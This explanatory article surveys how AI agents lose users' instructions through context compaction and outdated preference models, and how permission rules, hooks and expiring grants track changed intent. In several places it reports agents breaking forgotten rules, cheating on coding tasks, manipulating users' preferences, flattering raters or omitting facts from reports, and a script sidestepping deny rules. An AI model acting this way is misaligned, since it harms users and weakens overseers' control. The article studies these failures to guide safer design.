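|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude | 60 | 53 | 47 |

GLM appears to follow the rule when it works from its own summaries, but it broke the rule in more than half of its runs when DeepSeek wrote the summaries. A company that tests the agent without the model that will write its summaries could therefore get a misleadingly good result.

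Compaction increased violations most, from 0% to 50%, for rules that a company could just as easily have set differently, such as a $100 spending limit. Violations of rules that a model's training already supports, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, rose by about 6 percentage points. The manager's rule is arbitrary in the same way as the spending limit, because a model has no general reason to think that closing a large inactive account is wrong.

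Chen compared four compaction strategies. Agents broke the rule in 38% of runs when the software kept only recent turns, 36% with summaries built up in layers and 26% with a single summary. They never broke it when the software kept the oldest turn, which contained the rule. Violations increased with repeated compaction, reaching 78% after four rounds.

These percentages depend on how short the summary has to be. When Chen cut the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%. Real agents can usually write longer summaries, but they also have much more history to cover.

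### Why task scores hide the loss

Salle and colleagues tested stronger models on longer and more realistic work, including reproducing research papers, rebuilding existing programs from scratch and training small language models. They triggered compaction at different points between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. The timing made no measurable difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which can read about a million tokens, even though GPT-5.4 compacted its history about 15 times per run at the lowest setting. The older GPT-5.3-Codex did worse on the research papers when compaction was frequent, scoring 0.38 at the lowest setting compared with about 0.60 when compaction came later.

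The program-rebuilding tasks came with three rules against cheating: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. When models summarized their history, they were explicitly asked for "constraints, or preferences that should persist". On average, the first summary still left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93, and the thirtieth 2.65. Part of the rise probably reflects which models reached a thirtieth summary, because GPT-5.3-Codex summarized most often and left out the most rules, 2.73 per summary, compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6.

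Salle and colleagues suggest that models write down what they need to continue the task, which seldom includes rules about how to behave. Ordinary benchmarks miss the loss of these rules because they set a fixed goal at the start, involve no further user input and let the agent save its work in files. After a compaction, the agent can reread the files to find out where it was. The score measures the finished product, which may be just as good even if the agent has lost the rule.

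In the weekend example, the agent could check the bank's database to see which accounts it had already closed, but the database wouldn't contain the instruction to ask about the large ones. An agent that had lost that instruction might even score higher on a benchmark that counted closed accounts, because it wouldn't spend Sunday waiting for an answer.

To see what happens when a user gives instructions along the way, Salle and colleagues took 44 real coding sessions that included a compaction. They used a model to find 269 constraints that the user had stated and that still applied, and another model call to check each one against the next summary. The summaries dropped 19% overall, but the losses were uneven:

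| Type of constraint | Example | Share dropped |
|---|---|---|
| What to build | Show a warning under this condition | 6.2% |
| How to work | Pause for review between phases | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone | Don't touch this file | 36.8% |

Summaries omitted instructions about how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as they omitted descriptions of what to build. The manager's "ask me" rule is about how to work, and her exception for the client is about what to leave alone. "Close inactive accounts" describes the job, so a summary is most likely to keep that part.

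These sessions give a better idea of everyday losses than the 17% average in Wang and colleagues' test, because the users and their instructions were real. They still suggest that a rule like the manager's has roughly a one-in-three chance of disappearing at a single compaction. Salle and colleagues didn't measure whether the agents in those sessions later broke the dropped constraints. In the program-rebuilding tasks, agents that cheated began before the first compaction, so the lost rules can't explain why they started.

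### When the reviewer loses the rule too

An automated reviewer can enforce a user's instruction only if it has access to that instruction. Claude Code uses such a reviewer in its auto mode, which lets the agent work without routine approval prompts. If the user writes "don't push until I review", the reviewer will block the agent from pushing code to a shared repository. But Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* warns that this boundary can be lost if compaction removes the message that stated it.

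The agent and its reviewer could then lose the rule at the same time. On Sunday, the agent would propose closing a large account, and the reviewer would have no record that the manager wanted to be asked. The request they were working from would look complete to both.

### Keeping rules outside the summary

Wang and colleagues found that summaries kept more side constraints when the request for a summary specifically asked for them, but still under 40% in the chat histories. Users can also help by stating a constraint emphatically. In the tool-use histories, adding "for the rest of this session" and calling the constraint important raised one method's retention from 9% to 24%.

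The software can also leave part of the history unsummarised. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes an option that keeps the latest turns word for word. This would protect the manager's message on Saturday if compaction came soon afterwards, but not the rule she gave on Friday. Keeping the oldest turn, which worked so well in Chen's test, would preserve Friday's message in full, but Saturday's correction would be summarised with the middle of the history and might be lost. The agent would then have the exact wording of Friday's rule but no record that the manager had replaced it.

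A more thorough remedy is to store the constraints separately. Wang and colleagues gave this job to a small model that reads each user message, picks out any side constraint and adds it to a list. After a compaction, the agent receives the summary followed by the list:

new history = *C*(*H*) + *S*

The list of constraints, *S*, contained between 90% and 95% of them, depending on the type of history. The researchers gave a model questions with two possible answers, one of which respected the constraint. The model chose that answer about 54% of the time when it had only the summary, not much better than guessing, and at least 93% of the time when it also had the list. The small model took at most about 13 seconds to process a history of 100,000 tokens.

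Chen tested a similar method called pinning, in which the software exempts the rules from compaction and reinserts them word for word afterwards. Violations fell to zero in the main test, and pinning used about 47 tokens per compaction. It didn't make the agents overcautious, as they completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when they had the full history, including the rule. Pinning only works for rules that the software can extract and quote, so it can't protect an expectation that the manager never stated.

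Writing the rule in a file can work too, provided the software reloads the file after compaction. Tom's Hardware reported that after the inbox incident, Yue's agent added her rule to MEMORY.md, a file whose contents survive compaction. Loading the file only at the start isn't enough. In Chen's tests, compaction raised violations by 45 percentage points when the rule was a memory entry in the conversation, but did not raise them when it was in a system message that the software preserved.

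Saving the whole history to disk is less promising. Salle and colleagues found that it didn't improve task scores. They didn't report its effect on lost rules, but little would prompt an agent to search an old file for a rule missing from its summary. Anthropic recommends setting boundaries that must hold as permission rules, which the software enforces even if the summary omits them.

### When a stored rule outlives the wish behind it

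An agent that keeps a rule through every compaction can go on following it after the manager has dropped it. Wang and colleagues define a side constraint as applying until the user revises or revokes it, or until its scope ends, but the procedure they describe for building the list only adds constraints. Suppose the manager writes on Sunday, "you don't need to ask about large accounts any more". That message removes a constraint, so the small model might find nothing to add. If the next summary then leaves the message out, the agent will have only the old rule, which no longer reflects what the manager wants. StateForge avoids this in principle by removing requirements that no longer apply, although its tracker also makes mistakes.

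The harm from keeping an outdated instruction depends on whether it restricts the agent or gives it permission to act. If the manager's "ask me" rule lasts too long, she gets questions she doesn't need. If she had written "no need to ask about this client" on Friday and withdrawn it on Saturday, a list that kept only the first message could lead the agent to close accounts she had promised to keep open. It would therefore be sensible to keep restrictions until somebody lifts them and let permissions expire unless the user renews them.

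Protecting a rule against tampering can make it harder for the manager to change. To stop forged withdrawals, Chen tried adding a note to the pinned rule saying that nothing in the conversation could override it. But a genuine withdrawal typed by the manager would also arrive in the conversation, so the note would apply to it too. Chen concludes that changes to pinned rules need a trusted channel outside the text the model reads. The manager could, for example, edit the list on a settings page, though she would have to remember to do so.

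## Learned models of what the user wants

The manager never told the agent about her promise to her client, so no summary or list of rules can preserve it. To leave the client's small accounts open, the agent would have to infer that the manager no longer wants them closed. It could try to do this with a learned preference model, which predicts her wishes from her past behaviour.

### From past behaviour to a prediction

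A preference model can draw on choices between options, ratings of finished work, corrections, and notes that an agent saved in earlier conversations. Some agents simply keep the notes as text. If the manager has twice corrected an agent for closing a charity's account, it might save "prefers to keep charities open" and reread that line at the start of later tasks. Other systems turn the evidence into numbers. A common method is the Bradley-Terry model, which Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, write as:

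ln(P(A) / P(B)) = Σ *β*<sub>F</sub> × (A<sub>F</sub> − B<sub>F</sub>)

P(A) is the probability that the user picks option A over option B, and P(B) is the probability of the opposite choice. F is a feature of the options, such as how long an account has been idle, and A<sub>F</sub> is its value for option A. The weight *β*<sub>F</sub> measures how much the feature matters to the user. The software looks for the weights that best fit the user's recorded choices.

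Suppose the manager's choices in earlier clean-ups give a weight of 0.5 for each idle year and −2 for a phone call with the customer in the past week. Account A has been idle for five years, with no call. Account B has been idle for three years and belongs to the client she phoned on Saturday. The sum is 0.5 × (5 − 3) − 2 × (0 − 1) = 3, which gives a 95% probability that she would rather close A than B. The agent could then leave B open or ask her about it. If nobody logged the call, the sum is 1 and the probability falls to 73%.

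So a preference model can catch an unstated change if some trace of it reaches the data and the user reacts as she has before. The calculation works because the manager's circumstances changed while her weights stayed the same. The method fits one set of weights to all her choices, which assumes she made them all with the same priorities. If she used to close accounts whatever the customer said on the phone, but has now decided to be more accommodating, the old weights will give the wrong answer even with a perfect call log.

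### How steady people's answers are

Keswani and colleagues tested that assumption by asking people the same questions repeatedly for up to two weeks. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and drinking before diagnosis. Participants completed up to five sessions of 60 choices. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session, reshuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them. The results cover the 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks.

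On average, participants departed from their own most common answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the choice. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the features conflicted more. Keswani and colleagues take this as a sign that the reversals were more than random noise, but the Bradley-Terry model predicts the same pattern for somebody whose weights never change. If she has a 95% chance of picking A, two of her answers will differ about 10% of the time, compared with 48% if the chance is 60%.

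The researchers also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions. A person's models agreed slightly less as the time between sessions grew. Both the answers and the models were relatively unstable for 153 people and relatively stable for 147.

Instability made people harder to predict. When the researchers trained a Bradley-Terry model on some of each person's choices and tested it on others, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group than for the stable one. With a small language model trained on everybody's choices together, the gap was only 5 points, but that model made more errors for every group. When the researchers trained models on the unstable group's choices from one session and tested them on later sessions, the error rate rose significantly over time for three of the four training sessions.

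The participants were laypeople making hypothetical decisions in an unfamiliar field, so a manager's decisions about bank accounts may well be more stable. But the study lasted only days. If an agent relies on a year of stored memories, its model of the user has more time to become outdated.

### Telling a change of mind from noise

Suppose the manager reads ten account descriptions in January and says which accounts she would close. In June she reads the same ten and says she would now keep open two accounts she had said she would close, both of which belong to charities.

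One explanation is noise. Her real view is the same as in January, but she gives the wrong answer with some probability *e* each time. Her two answers about an account differ when exactly one of them is a slip, which has the probability:

2*e*(1 − *e*)

If *e* is 0.11, this comes to about 0.2, or two reversals in ten. A slip rate of 11% is well within the range that Keswani and colleagues found. The other explanation is that she makes no slips but has decided to stop closing charities' accounts, which also produces two reversals in ten. If she has changed her mind, the agent should leave the next charity's account open, but if she slipped, it is a coincidence that both customers are charities, and the agent has no reason to treat the next charity differently.

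The charity connection is not proof of a real change, because the agent would notice it only after seeing the answers, and with a dozen features on file, two accounts will often have something in common. Asking her again would help a little. If she has changed her mind, she will say "keep" for both accounts. If the reversals were noise, and either of her earlier answers about an account is equally likely to be the mistake, she will say "keep" for each account half the time and for both a quarter of the time. An agent that began with even odds would therefore be 80% sure of a real change after hearing "keep" twice.

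Even a real shift in her choices could have a cause that the agent should ignore. Many participants in the kidney study relied on fewer features in later sessions. They may have been tired, which would make their earlier answers the better guide, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would favor the later ones. Their choices fit both explanations, so Keswani and colleagues argue that researchers also need to collect people's reasons. If somebody asked the manager for her reasons, a short answer could settle the question about charities.

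Without the reasons, a designer has to guess how quickly a preference model should change. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, describe an assistant that updates its estimate like this:

M(*t* + 1) = (1 − *λ*) × M(*t*) + *λ* × V(*t*)

M is the assistant's estimate of the user's values, V is what the user values now, and *λ* is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. If the user's values change suddenly, the estimate takes seven updates to move about halfway to the new values when *λ* is 0.1. When *λ* is 0.5 it takes one, but a single slip by the user would move the estimate just as far. The equation leaves out slips because it assumes the assistant observes V directly, whereas a real assistant can observe only the user's behaviour. No learning rate will help if the manager does nothing the agent can observe between Saturday's call and Monday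 morning.

### When the agent changes what the user wants

An agent that works with somebody every day can also influence what that person wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend a standard model of decision-making to include this. In an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent moves through a series of states by taking actions, and a fixed reward function scores each step. The agent looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total. The extended version is a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, with five parts:

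*M* = ⟨*S*, *Θ*, *A*, *T*, *R*<sub>θ</sub>⟩

- *S* is the set of possible states of the world, such as which accounts are open.
- *Θ* is the set of the user's possible states of mind. Each state of mind, *θ*, includes anything that affects the user's judgement, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- *A* is the set of actions available to the agent.
- *T* gives the probability of each next state of the world and of the user's mind, given the current ones and the agent's action.
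- *R*<sub>θ</sub> scores a step as the user would judge it in state of mind *θ*.

The same step can now have several scores. Closing one of the client's accounts might be worth 1 to the manager on Friday and −10 after the phone call. Carroll and colleagues call a problem "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best as judged from every state of mind the user could reach.

The weekend task is ambiguous in this sense, although hardly anyone would say that Friday's view should prevail. The manager changed her mind for a good reason, and the agent did not cause the change, but the formalism does not represent her reasons. Carroll and colleagues point out that an influence described by the same mathematics can look sinister or welcome depending on the story attached to it.

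They illustrate the danger with Bob, whose assistant can show him conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this and scores the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later one at 100. His total score is therefore zero after two steps and positive from the third. If the assistant maximizes that total, with each score reflecting Bob's views at the time, its best policy over three or more steps is to convert him.

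### Eight ways to choose whose judgement counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer could give the agent. They differ in which of the user's possible viewpoints score the agent's actions:

| Objective | Viewpoint that counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's at each moment | Rewards turning the user into someone easier to please |
| Final reward | The user's at the end | Ignores earlier objections, so any influence that wins approval pays |
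| Initial reward | The user's at the start | Tends to lock in old preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the user would have held without the agent | Gives up on helping the user's preferences improve beyond that, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user's at each moment, with a ban on altering how preferences would naturally develop | May allow little except inaction |
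| Myopic reward | The user's now, looking only one step ahead | Makes the agent less capable and still permits quick tricks such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to pick it |
| ParetoUD | Every one the user could reach | Often leaves inaction as the only option |

Existing training methods resemble some of these objectives, even if their designers never chose among them. Recommender systems that learn from clicks come close to real-time reward, because each click reflects the user's state of mind at that moment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's responses, and training favours the kind they prefer. This resembles final reward, because people judge a response after reading it. A model can do well under that method by flattering its judges or hiding information from them. If the manager rated her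 agent on Monday morning, a report that left out the client's closed accounts might earn a better rating than an honest one.

An agent that scores everything by the user's initial preferences gains nothing by changing them, but it can still act against what the user later wants or would have come to want. Carroll and colleagues give two examples. A therapy chatbot that learns what Charlie wants while he endorses an unhealthy way of thinking will keep encouraging it, even if he would otherwise have come to question it. Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial ambition will make him a poet and keep him at it, although he scores every step from then on at −10.

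Limiting how far ahead the agent plans doesn't reliably help either. A short horizon rules out slow manipulation and makes manipulation in general less worthwhile, but it can also lead the agent to overlook the long-term harm of something like clickbait, which gets attention now and loses the user's trust later. Carroll and colleagues analyze long horizons in a case where the user has two possible states of mind and the agent can cause a permanent switch to the second. They prove that a sufficiently long horizon always creates an incentive to influence the user if the user's average real-time score can be higher after the switch than it could ever be without it.

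ParetoUD is the researchers' own proposal. It accepts a policy π only if every reachable state of mind rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

EU<sub>θ</sub>(π) ≥ EU<sub>θ</sub>(π<sub>noop</sub>) for every *θ* in *Θ*

EU<sub>θ</sub> is the expected total score from viewpoint *θ*, and π<sub>noop</sub> is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that meet the condition, the agent must choose one that can't be improved from one viewpoint without making it worse from another. If the agent considers the client's accounts separately, it leaves them open, because after the call the manager prefers inaction. But it might still close them if it considers the whole weekend, because the condition compares totals, and 397 welcome closures could outweigh three broken promises. If the manager could also come to want no closures at all, perhaps because her employer freezes closures for an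 audit, the agent may not be able to close any accounts.

Carroll and colleagues assume that the agent knows the user's possible states of mind and how they change. Real agents would have to learn this from the kind of noisy evidence described above. The researchers argue that their assumption strengthens their conclusion, since choosing an objective is hard even with perfect knowledge. Their examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail in an ordinary office.

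### An experiment on experts

Agents can influence people's decisions without any incentive to do so. In October 2026, *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin reported a randomized trial with 50 professional data analysts. Anthropic's summary of the trial, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), describes the usual assumption that experts who delegate work to an agent still make the decisions that matter.

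The analysts worked with Claude Code to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended whether to expand or end it. The evaluation required four choices between two defensible options, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost. For each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the analysts didn't know this. The agent had instructions to argue honestly and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

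The analysts sided with the agent 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. When an analyst had already taken a position and the agent disagreed, the analyst switched in 60% of cases, according to KIberblick's German trade press report *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026). The coin flip for the final recommendation had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. But the agent's positions on the four earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. Herdağdelen and colleagues call this last analysis exploratory.

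When the analysts explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Slightly more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

The trial may overstate what happens in everyday work, because the agent was told to take a side and the analysts were new to the subject. In 77% of the decisions, the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a position, so many analysts probably had no opinion to give up. The trial also measured choices made in about an hour, not lasting preferences. Still, agents also favor some options without being told to. KIberblick reports that when the researchers ran the agent without assigned positions, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs.

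A system that learns from its user's choices can record its own suggestions as the user's preferences. Suppose the agent suggests treating automatic interest payments as inactivity, and the manager agrees because she has no strong view. If the agent saves this as her preference, next year's agent will apply it as something she wants. The record looks like independent evidence about her even though it partly reflects the agent's suggestion.

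Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could present the best case for every option, or ask for the user's view before giving their own. Turner (2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*) thinks users can get some of this by giving the agent a file of standing instructions to make such choices explicit and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. Recording who proposed each option would also help a preference model, because the software could then give less weight to choices that merely follow the agent's suggestion.

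### Which preferences should count

In the weekend example, the manager's current preferences should clearly govern, because they reflect a promise she has made and nobody manipulated her. Carroll and colleagues describe a harder case. Alice, who has health problems, tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her a burger. If the assistant always follows the latest request, people can't use it to commit in advance to resisting temptation. If it holds Alice to her earlier instruction, it overrides an adult who has told it what she wants.

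The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, whom Tomašev and colleagues cite, proposes that a person whose values change should be guided by a weighted combination of their past, present and expected future values. This avoids relying only on the values held at one moment, but somebody still has to set the weights. It is also hard to apply when the agent influences the user's future values, since the agent could improve its results by steering the user towards values that are easy to satisfy.

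Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reject the search for a single correct version. They argue that preferences come in layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and personal identity to abstract values, and that people partly form them by interacting with the world. An assistant will therefore influence its user whatever it does. Kanwal and Tran would let it pursue the user's wellbeing only within limits on how it may change the person. One limit covers the conflict between layers that builds up over time:

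J<sub>coh</sub> = Σ *γ*<sup>t</sup> × D<sub>coh</sub>(*θ*<sub>t</sub>, *s*<sub>t</sub>) ≤ *ε*<sub>coh</sub>

D<sub>coh</sub> measures how strongly the layers disagree at time *t*, given the situation *s*<sub>t</sub>. The factor *γ* can give later conflicts less weight, and *ε*<sub>coh</sub> is the most conflict the designer will tolerate. Another constraint limits how much of what happened the user regrets when looking back at the end.

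For Alice, the burger satisfies a want but conflicts with a longer-term goal, so under the first limit the assistant has a reason to remind her of her plan. The second limit seems open to the same objection as final reward, because an assistant that shapes the later Alice can also shape what she regrets. Kanwal and Tran would reply that their framework also restricts manipulation and the distortion of beliefs, but those restrictions help only if somebody can measure both. Kanwal and Tran describe their formulas as a starting point and leave open how to measure disagreement between layers.

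They also criticise ParetoUD for being so cautious that it would often recommend doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues accept this, but reply that if no action is acceptable from every viewpoint, designers should perhaps ask whether to build the system at all. The disagreement is partly about which mistake is worse. In the weekend example, waiting until Monday does the company little harm, while breaking a promise could lose it a client. But a health assistant too cautious to ever influence anyone is useless.

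Tomašev and colleagues are more concerned about assistants that hold people to their old values. In their mathematical model, the assistant pulls its user towards its own, slightly outdated estimate of what the user values, while circumstances move on at a steady speed *v*. In the simplest case, with one user and no social influence, the user ends up behind those circumstances by a distance of:

((*α* + *λ*) / (*λ* × *w*)) × *v*

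Here *α* is the strength of the assistant's pull, *λ* is its learning rate and *w* is how quickly the user learns from experience. With the simulations' default settings (*α* and *λ* both 0.1, *w* 0.05), the user is 40 steps behind. Without the assistant's pull, the lag is 20 steps. People may not notice, because in the model they keep using an assistant as long as its estimate is close to their own values, even if both are out of date. Michael Schrage of MIT makes a similar argument without the mathematics. According to MIT IDE, he thinks an agent that perfectly matches what somebody wanted yesterday can keep them from changing.

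Tomašev and colleagues conclude that assistants should adapt faster and exert less pull when circumstances are changing. But their model uses no data from real users, and it makes adaptation beneficial by assuming that each environment has a best set of values. They acknowledge that resisting social change is sometimes morally necessary. The trial with the data analysts also suggests a different kind of influence, since the analysts moved towards the agent's randomly assigned position rather than their own past views.

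An agent that can't tell which preferences should count could ask, and the answer would usually be better evidence than a prediction. (Uncertainty about what a person wants can also give an agent a reason to let that person stop it, which researchers study as the off-switch game.) But Kanwal and Tran point out that a question can influence its answer. People judge a medical treatment more favourably when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the numbers are equivalent. Similarly, the manager might approve "close three dormant accounts" and refuse "close three accounts belonging to the client you phoned on Saturday".

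## Permissions set in advance

With permission rules, somebody decides in advance which types of action the agent may take, and the software around the model checks each tool call against those decisions before running it. A preference model can only estimate whether the manager still wants an account closed, but this check involves no estimate. Anthropic says in its guide to Claude Code's permissions that the software enforces the rules, not the model. An instruction in the conversation affects what the model tries to do but doesn't change what the software allows.

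A permission rule set in advance still holds when the model has lost or misread an instruction, but it also stays the same when the manager changes her mind in the conversation.

### Allow, ask and deny

Claude Code has three kinds of rule. An allow rule lets an action run without the user's approval, an ask rule requires approval each time, and a deny rule blocks the action. Each rule names a tool, sometimes followed by a pattern in brackets. For example, `Bash(git push *)` covers shell commands that begin with "git push", which send code to a shared repository. Other patterns cover the files in a folder or the pages on a website.

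The software checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and the first match decides, even if a later rule is more specific. If a company denies every command that controls its Amazon cloud services, an employee can't exempt a harmless one by adding a narrow allow rule. Rules can come from the user, the project or the organisation, and a deny rule from any of them overrides an allow rule from the others.

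Docker's agent software instead checks deny rules first, then allow rules, then ask rules, so an ask rule has no effect on an action that an allow rule already covers. If the manager allowed an action on Friday and adds an ask rule for it on Saturday, Claude Code will start asking her, but Docker's software will keep acting without asking until she narrows or removes the allow rule.

### One closure, step by step

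Suppose the manager's agent is Claude Code, and it closes accounts through a command-line program called `bank`. On Friday it asks permission to close the first account on its list. The manager has just requested hundreds of closures, so she chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", and the software saves the allow rule `Bash(bank close *)`.

On Sunday the agent proposes `bank close 4417`, which would close one of the client's small accounts. The software checks it as follows:

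1. The company's only deny rule covers `bank transfer *`, so it doesn't match.
2. There are no ask rules.
3. Friday's allow rule matches, and the command runs.

The manager told the agent to ask before closing a large account, but she can't turn that into an ask rule. The software matches the text of the command, which contains the account number but not the balance. An ask rule for `bank close *` would protect the large accounts, but it would also trigger a question for every other account among the 400. Without that rule, her instruction exists only in the conversation, where compaction can remove it.

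She can express her promise to the client more easily, by adding a deny rule for each of the client's three account numbers. These rules will override Friday's allow rule. Claude Code applies rule changes from the next tool call. Earlier versions waited until the turn ended, which for this agent could have been Monday morning.

Even then, the deny rules match only the text of the command. If the agent writes a loop that reads account numbers from its saved file, the command won't contain "4417" and the rule for that account won't apply. Anthropic warns that such a rule covers the form of a command that the model usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program".

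Rules are even coarser for tools that a company connects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to link agents to outside services. A settings file can allow or deny an MCP tool as a whole, but Claude Code skips any rule there that specifies the tool's inputs. To block one account number, the manager would have to pass a deny rule as a command-line option.

A company that wants finer control can write a hook, a program that Claude Code runs before a tool call and that can block the call or make Claude Code ask first. A hook could look up the balance of account 4417 and ask the manager only if it was large. It could also check the customer's record for a "do not close" flag. Because it checks these records just before the agent acts, a hook can catch a change of intent that nobody has told the agent about, provided somebody has recorded the change where the hook checks.

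### What a later message can override

The manager may assume that a clear message on Saturday replaces whatever she agreed to on Friday. In Claude Code, that depends on where the earlier decision is stored. Some limits belong to the permission rules and others to the automated reviewer, which in auto mode handles most actions that no rule has settled. Anthropic describes the reviewer's limits as follows, alongside the permission rules:

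| Earlier decision | Effect | Can a later message override it? |
|---|---|---|
| Deny rule | Blocks the action | No |
| Ask rule | Puts a question to the user | No, the question still appears |
| Allow rule | Runs the action without asking | No, the rule stays in force |
| Reviewer's hard limit | Blocks the action | No |
| Reviewer's soft limit | Blocks the action | Yes, if the message specifically describes the action |
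| Limit stated in conversation | Reviewer blocks matching actions | Yes |

The problem here is the third row. If the manager types "leave this client's accounts open", the reviewer should treat her message as a reason to block those closures. But according to Anthropic's description of the order of checks, an action that matches an allow rule normally runs without reaching the reviewer. Friday's rule matches `bank close 4417`, so the reviewer apparently would not check that command against Saturday's message. The accounts would then stay open only if the model itself followed her message.

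One setting suspends all allow rules for shell commands in auto mode, so the reviewer checks each command. It slows the agent down, and the manager would have to know she needed it.

Permission given in conversation is much narrower than a saved rule. Clicking "don't ask again" at a shell prompt creates a permanent rule. If the user instead types approval for an action that the reviewer has blocked, the approval normally covers that action once, unless the user says it should last.

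### What a permission leaves out

The rule `Bash(bank close *)` specifies a tool and an action, and the settings file that holds it determines where it applies. The format has no field for a date, a purpose or a condition, so the rule doesn't record that the manager granted it for one weekend's work, before she spoke to the client. If she asks an agent in the same project next June to tidy up duplicate records, and it decides to close some accounts to do so, the permission she granted on Friday will still cover it.

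The gap between permission and intent can be written with two sets. Let *P* be the actions that the rules allow, and *W*(*t*) the actions that the principal wants at time *t*. The actions that the agent can take although the principal doesn't want them are:

*P* ∖ *W*(*t*)

Suppose *P* and *W*(*t*) are the same on Friday. The phone call then removes three closures from *W*(*t*) but leaves *P* unchanged, so those three closures are now in *P* but not in *W*(*t*). The permission is still as valid as it was on Friday, because its validity never depended on what the manager wanted at the moment of the closure.

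When the rules allow too much, the software doesn't stop the agent, so it carries on. A change in the other direction is much easier to notice. If the manager decides she also wants some transfers made, those actions are in *W*(*t*) but not in *P*. The agent tries one, the software stops it, and somebody finds out that the rules are out of date.

### How grants accumulate

People have little reason to remove permissions, but they have a reason to add them: each permission question interrupts their work, and one click prevents it from coming back. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, that approval lasts until the end of the session for file edits, but permanently within the same project for shell commands. When the user approves several commands joined together, the software may save up to five separate rules.

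Removing a permission can take more than one step because Claude Code combines the lists from different settings files. As *Stop asking me* (2026) explains, a narrow list of allowed commands in one project doesn't cancel a broad permission in the user's personal settings. If a manager deletes `bank close *` from one file, another file may still allow it. A deny rule is more reliable, though it may block next year's clean-up if she forgets about it.

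Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that, by June, 49.5% of active command-line users had created an allow rule, which approves shell commands in advance. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent. If both figures are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, almost everyone with an allow rule had a broad one. The share of users with an allow rule was growing by about one percentage point a week, and 25% of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks.

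Anthropic published these numbers to argue for replacing most permission questions with its automated reviewer, and the numbers describe software developers, not bank managers. Some of the sessions without checks may also have run in isolated environments, the only place where Anthropic recommends turning checks off. Even so, a broad permission can override a narrow prohibition. If the manager once allowed all Python programs, the agent could write a script that closes accounts and run it with `python tidy.py`. Her deny rules for the client's account numbers wouldn't match that command, because it doesn't contain them.

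Auto mode suspends the broadest allow rules while it is running and restores them when the user switches to another mode. Narrow rules stay in force, and these would probably include `Bash(bank close *)`, the permission that matters most in the weekend example, because it permits only one kind of action.

### Permissions that expire

An obvious remedy is to give each permission an end date. If somebody reconsiders a permission every *T* hours during a run of *H* hours, the principal has to answer about *H*/*T* questions. A change of mind at a random moment then waits *T*/2 hours on average before the next question. There are 45 hours between the manager's phone call and her return to work, which gives the following choices:

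| Permission lasts | Questions over 45 hours | Average wait after a change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 45 | 30 minutes |
| 8 hours | About 6 | 4 hours |
| 24 hours | About 2 | 12 hours |

These figures depend on the manager answering at once, even at three in the morning, and thinking of her client when she does. A question such as "May I continue closing inactive accounts?" might not remind her of the client. If the agent has to wait for an answer, she may return on Monday to find most of the work undone, which would be inconvenient but would protect the client.

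Systems with short-lived credentials usually avoid this burden by letting software renew the credentials. *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026), an Internet-Draft (a working document, not an agreed standard), proposes a way for agents to identify themselves and get access to online services. Under the draft, an agent's identity token, a signed credential that proves which agent is making a request, should last no more than 24 hours. Tokens for particular services also expire, and Hardt describes each renewal as a chance for everyone involved to decide again. With a one-hour token, the user's server, the service and any separate access server could do so every hour.

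But a new decision helps only if it uses up-to-date information. The company that issues the agent's identity may check the agent's device security or account status, but neither would reveal a promise the user made to a client. If the user's server renews a token by checking the consent given on Friday, it will get the same answer as on Friday. Automatic renewal limits the damage from a stolen credential and lets a withdrawal of consent take effect fairly soon, but it doesn't by itself detect that the user has changed their mind.

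### Permissions tied to a purpose

Hardt's draft also includes missions, which record why the agent needs access. The agent writes a description of what it intends to do, which the user can question and refine before approving. Later requests for access refer to the mission, so the user's server can have a person or an AI model judge them against the mission's purpose and the history of the work. Once the work appears complete, the agent sends the user a summary and proposes to end the mission.

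The manager's mission might be "close inactive customer accounts this weekend", which would prevent some of the problems with `bank close *`. An agent running next June couldn't use that mission to tidy up duplicate records, because the purpose is different and the mission should have ended by then. The mission wouldn't protect the client's small accounts, though, because it covers closing them.

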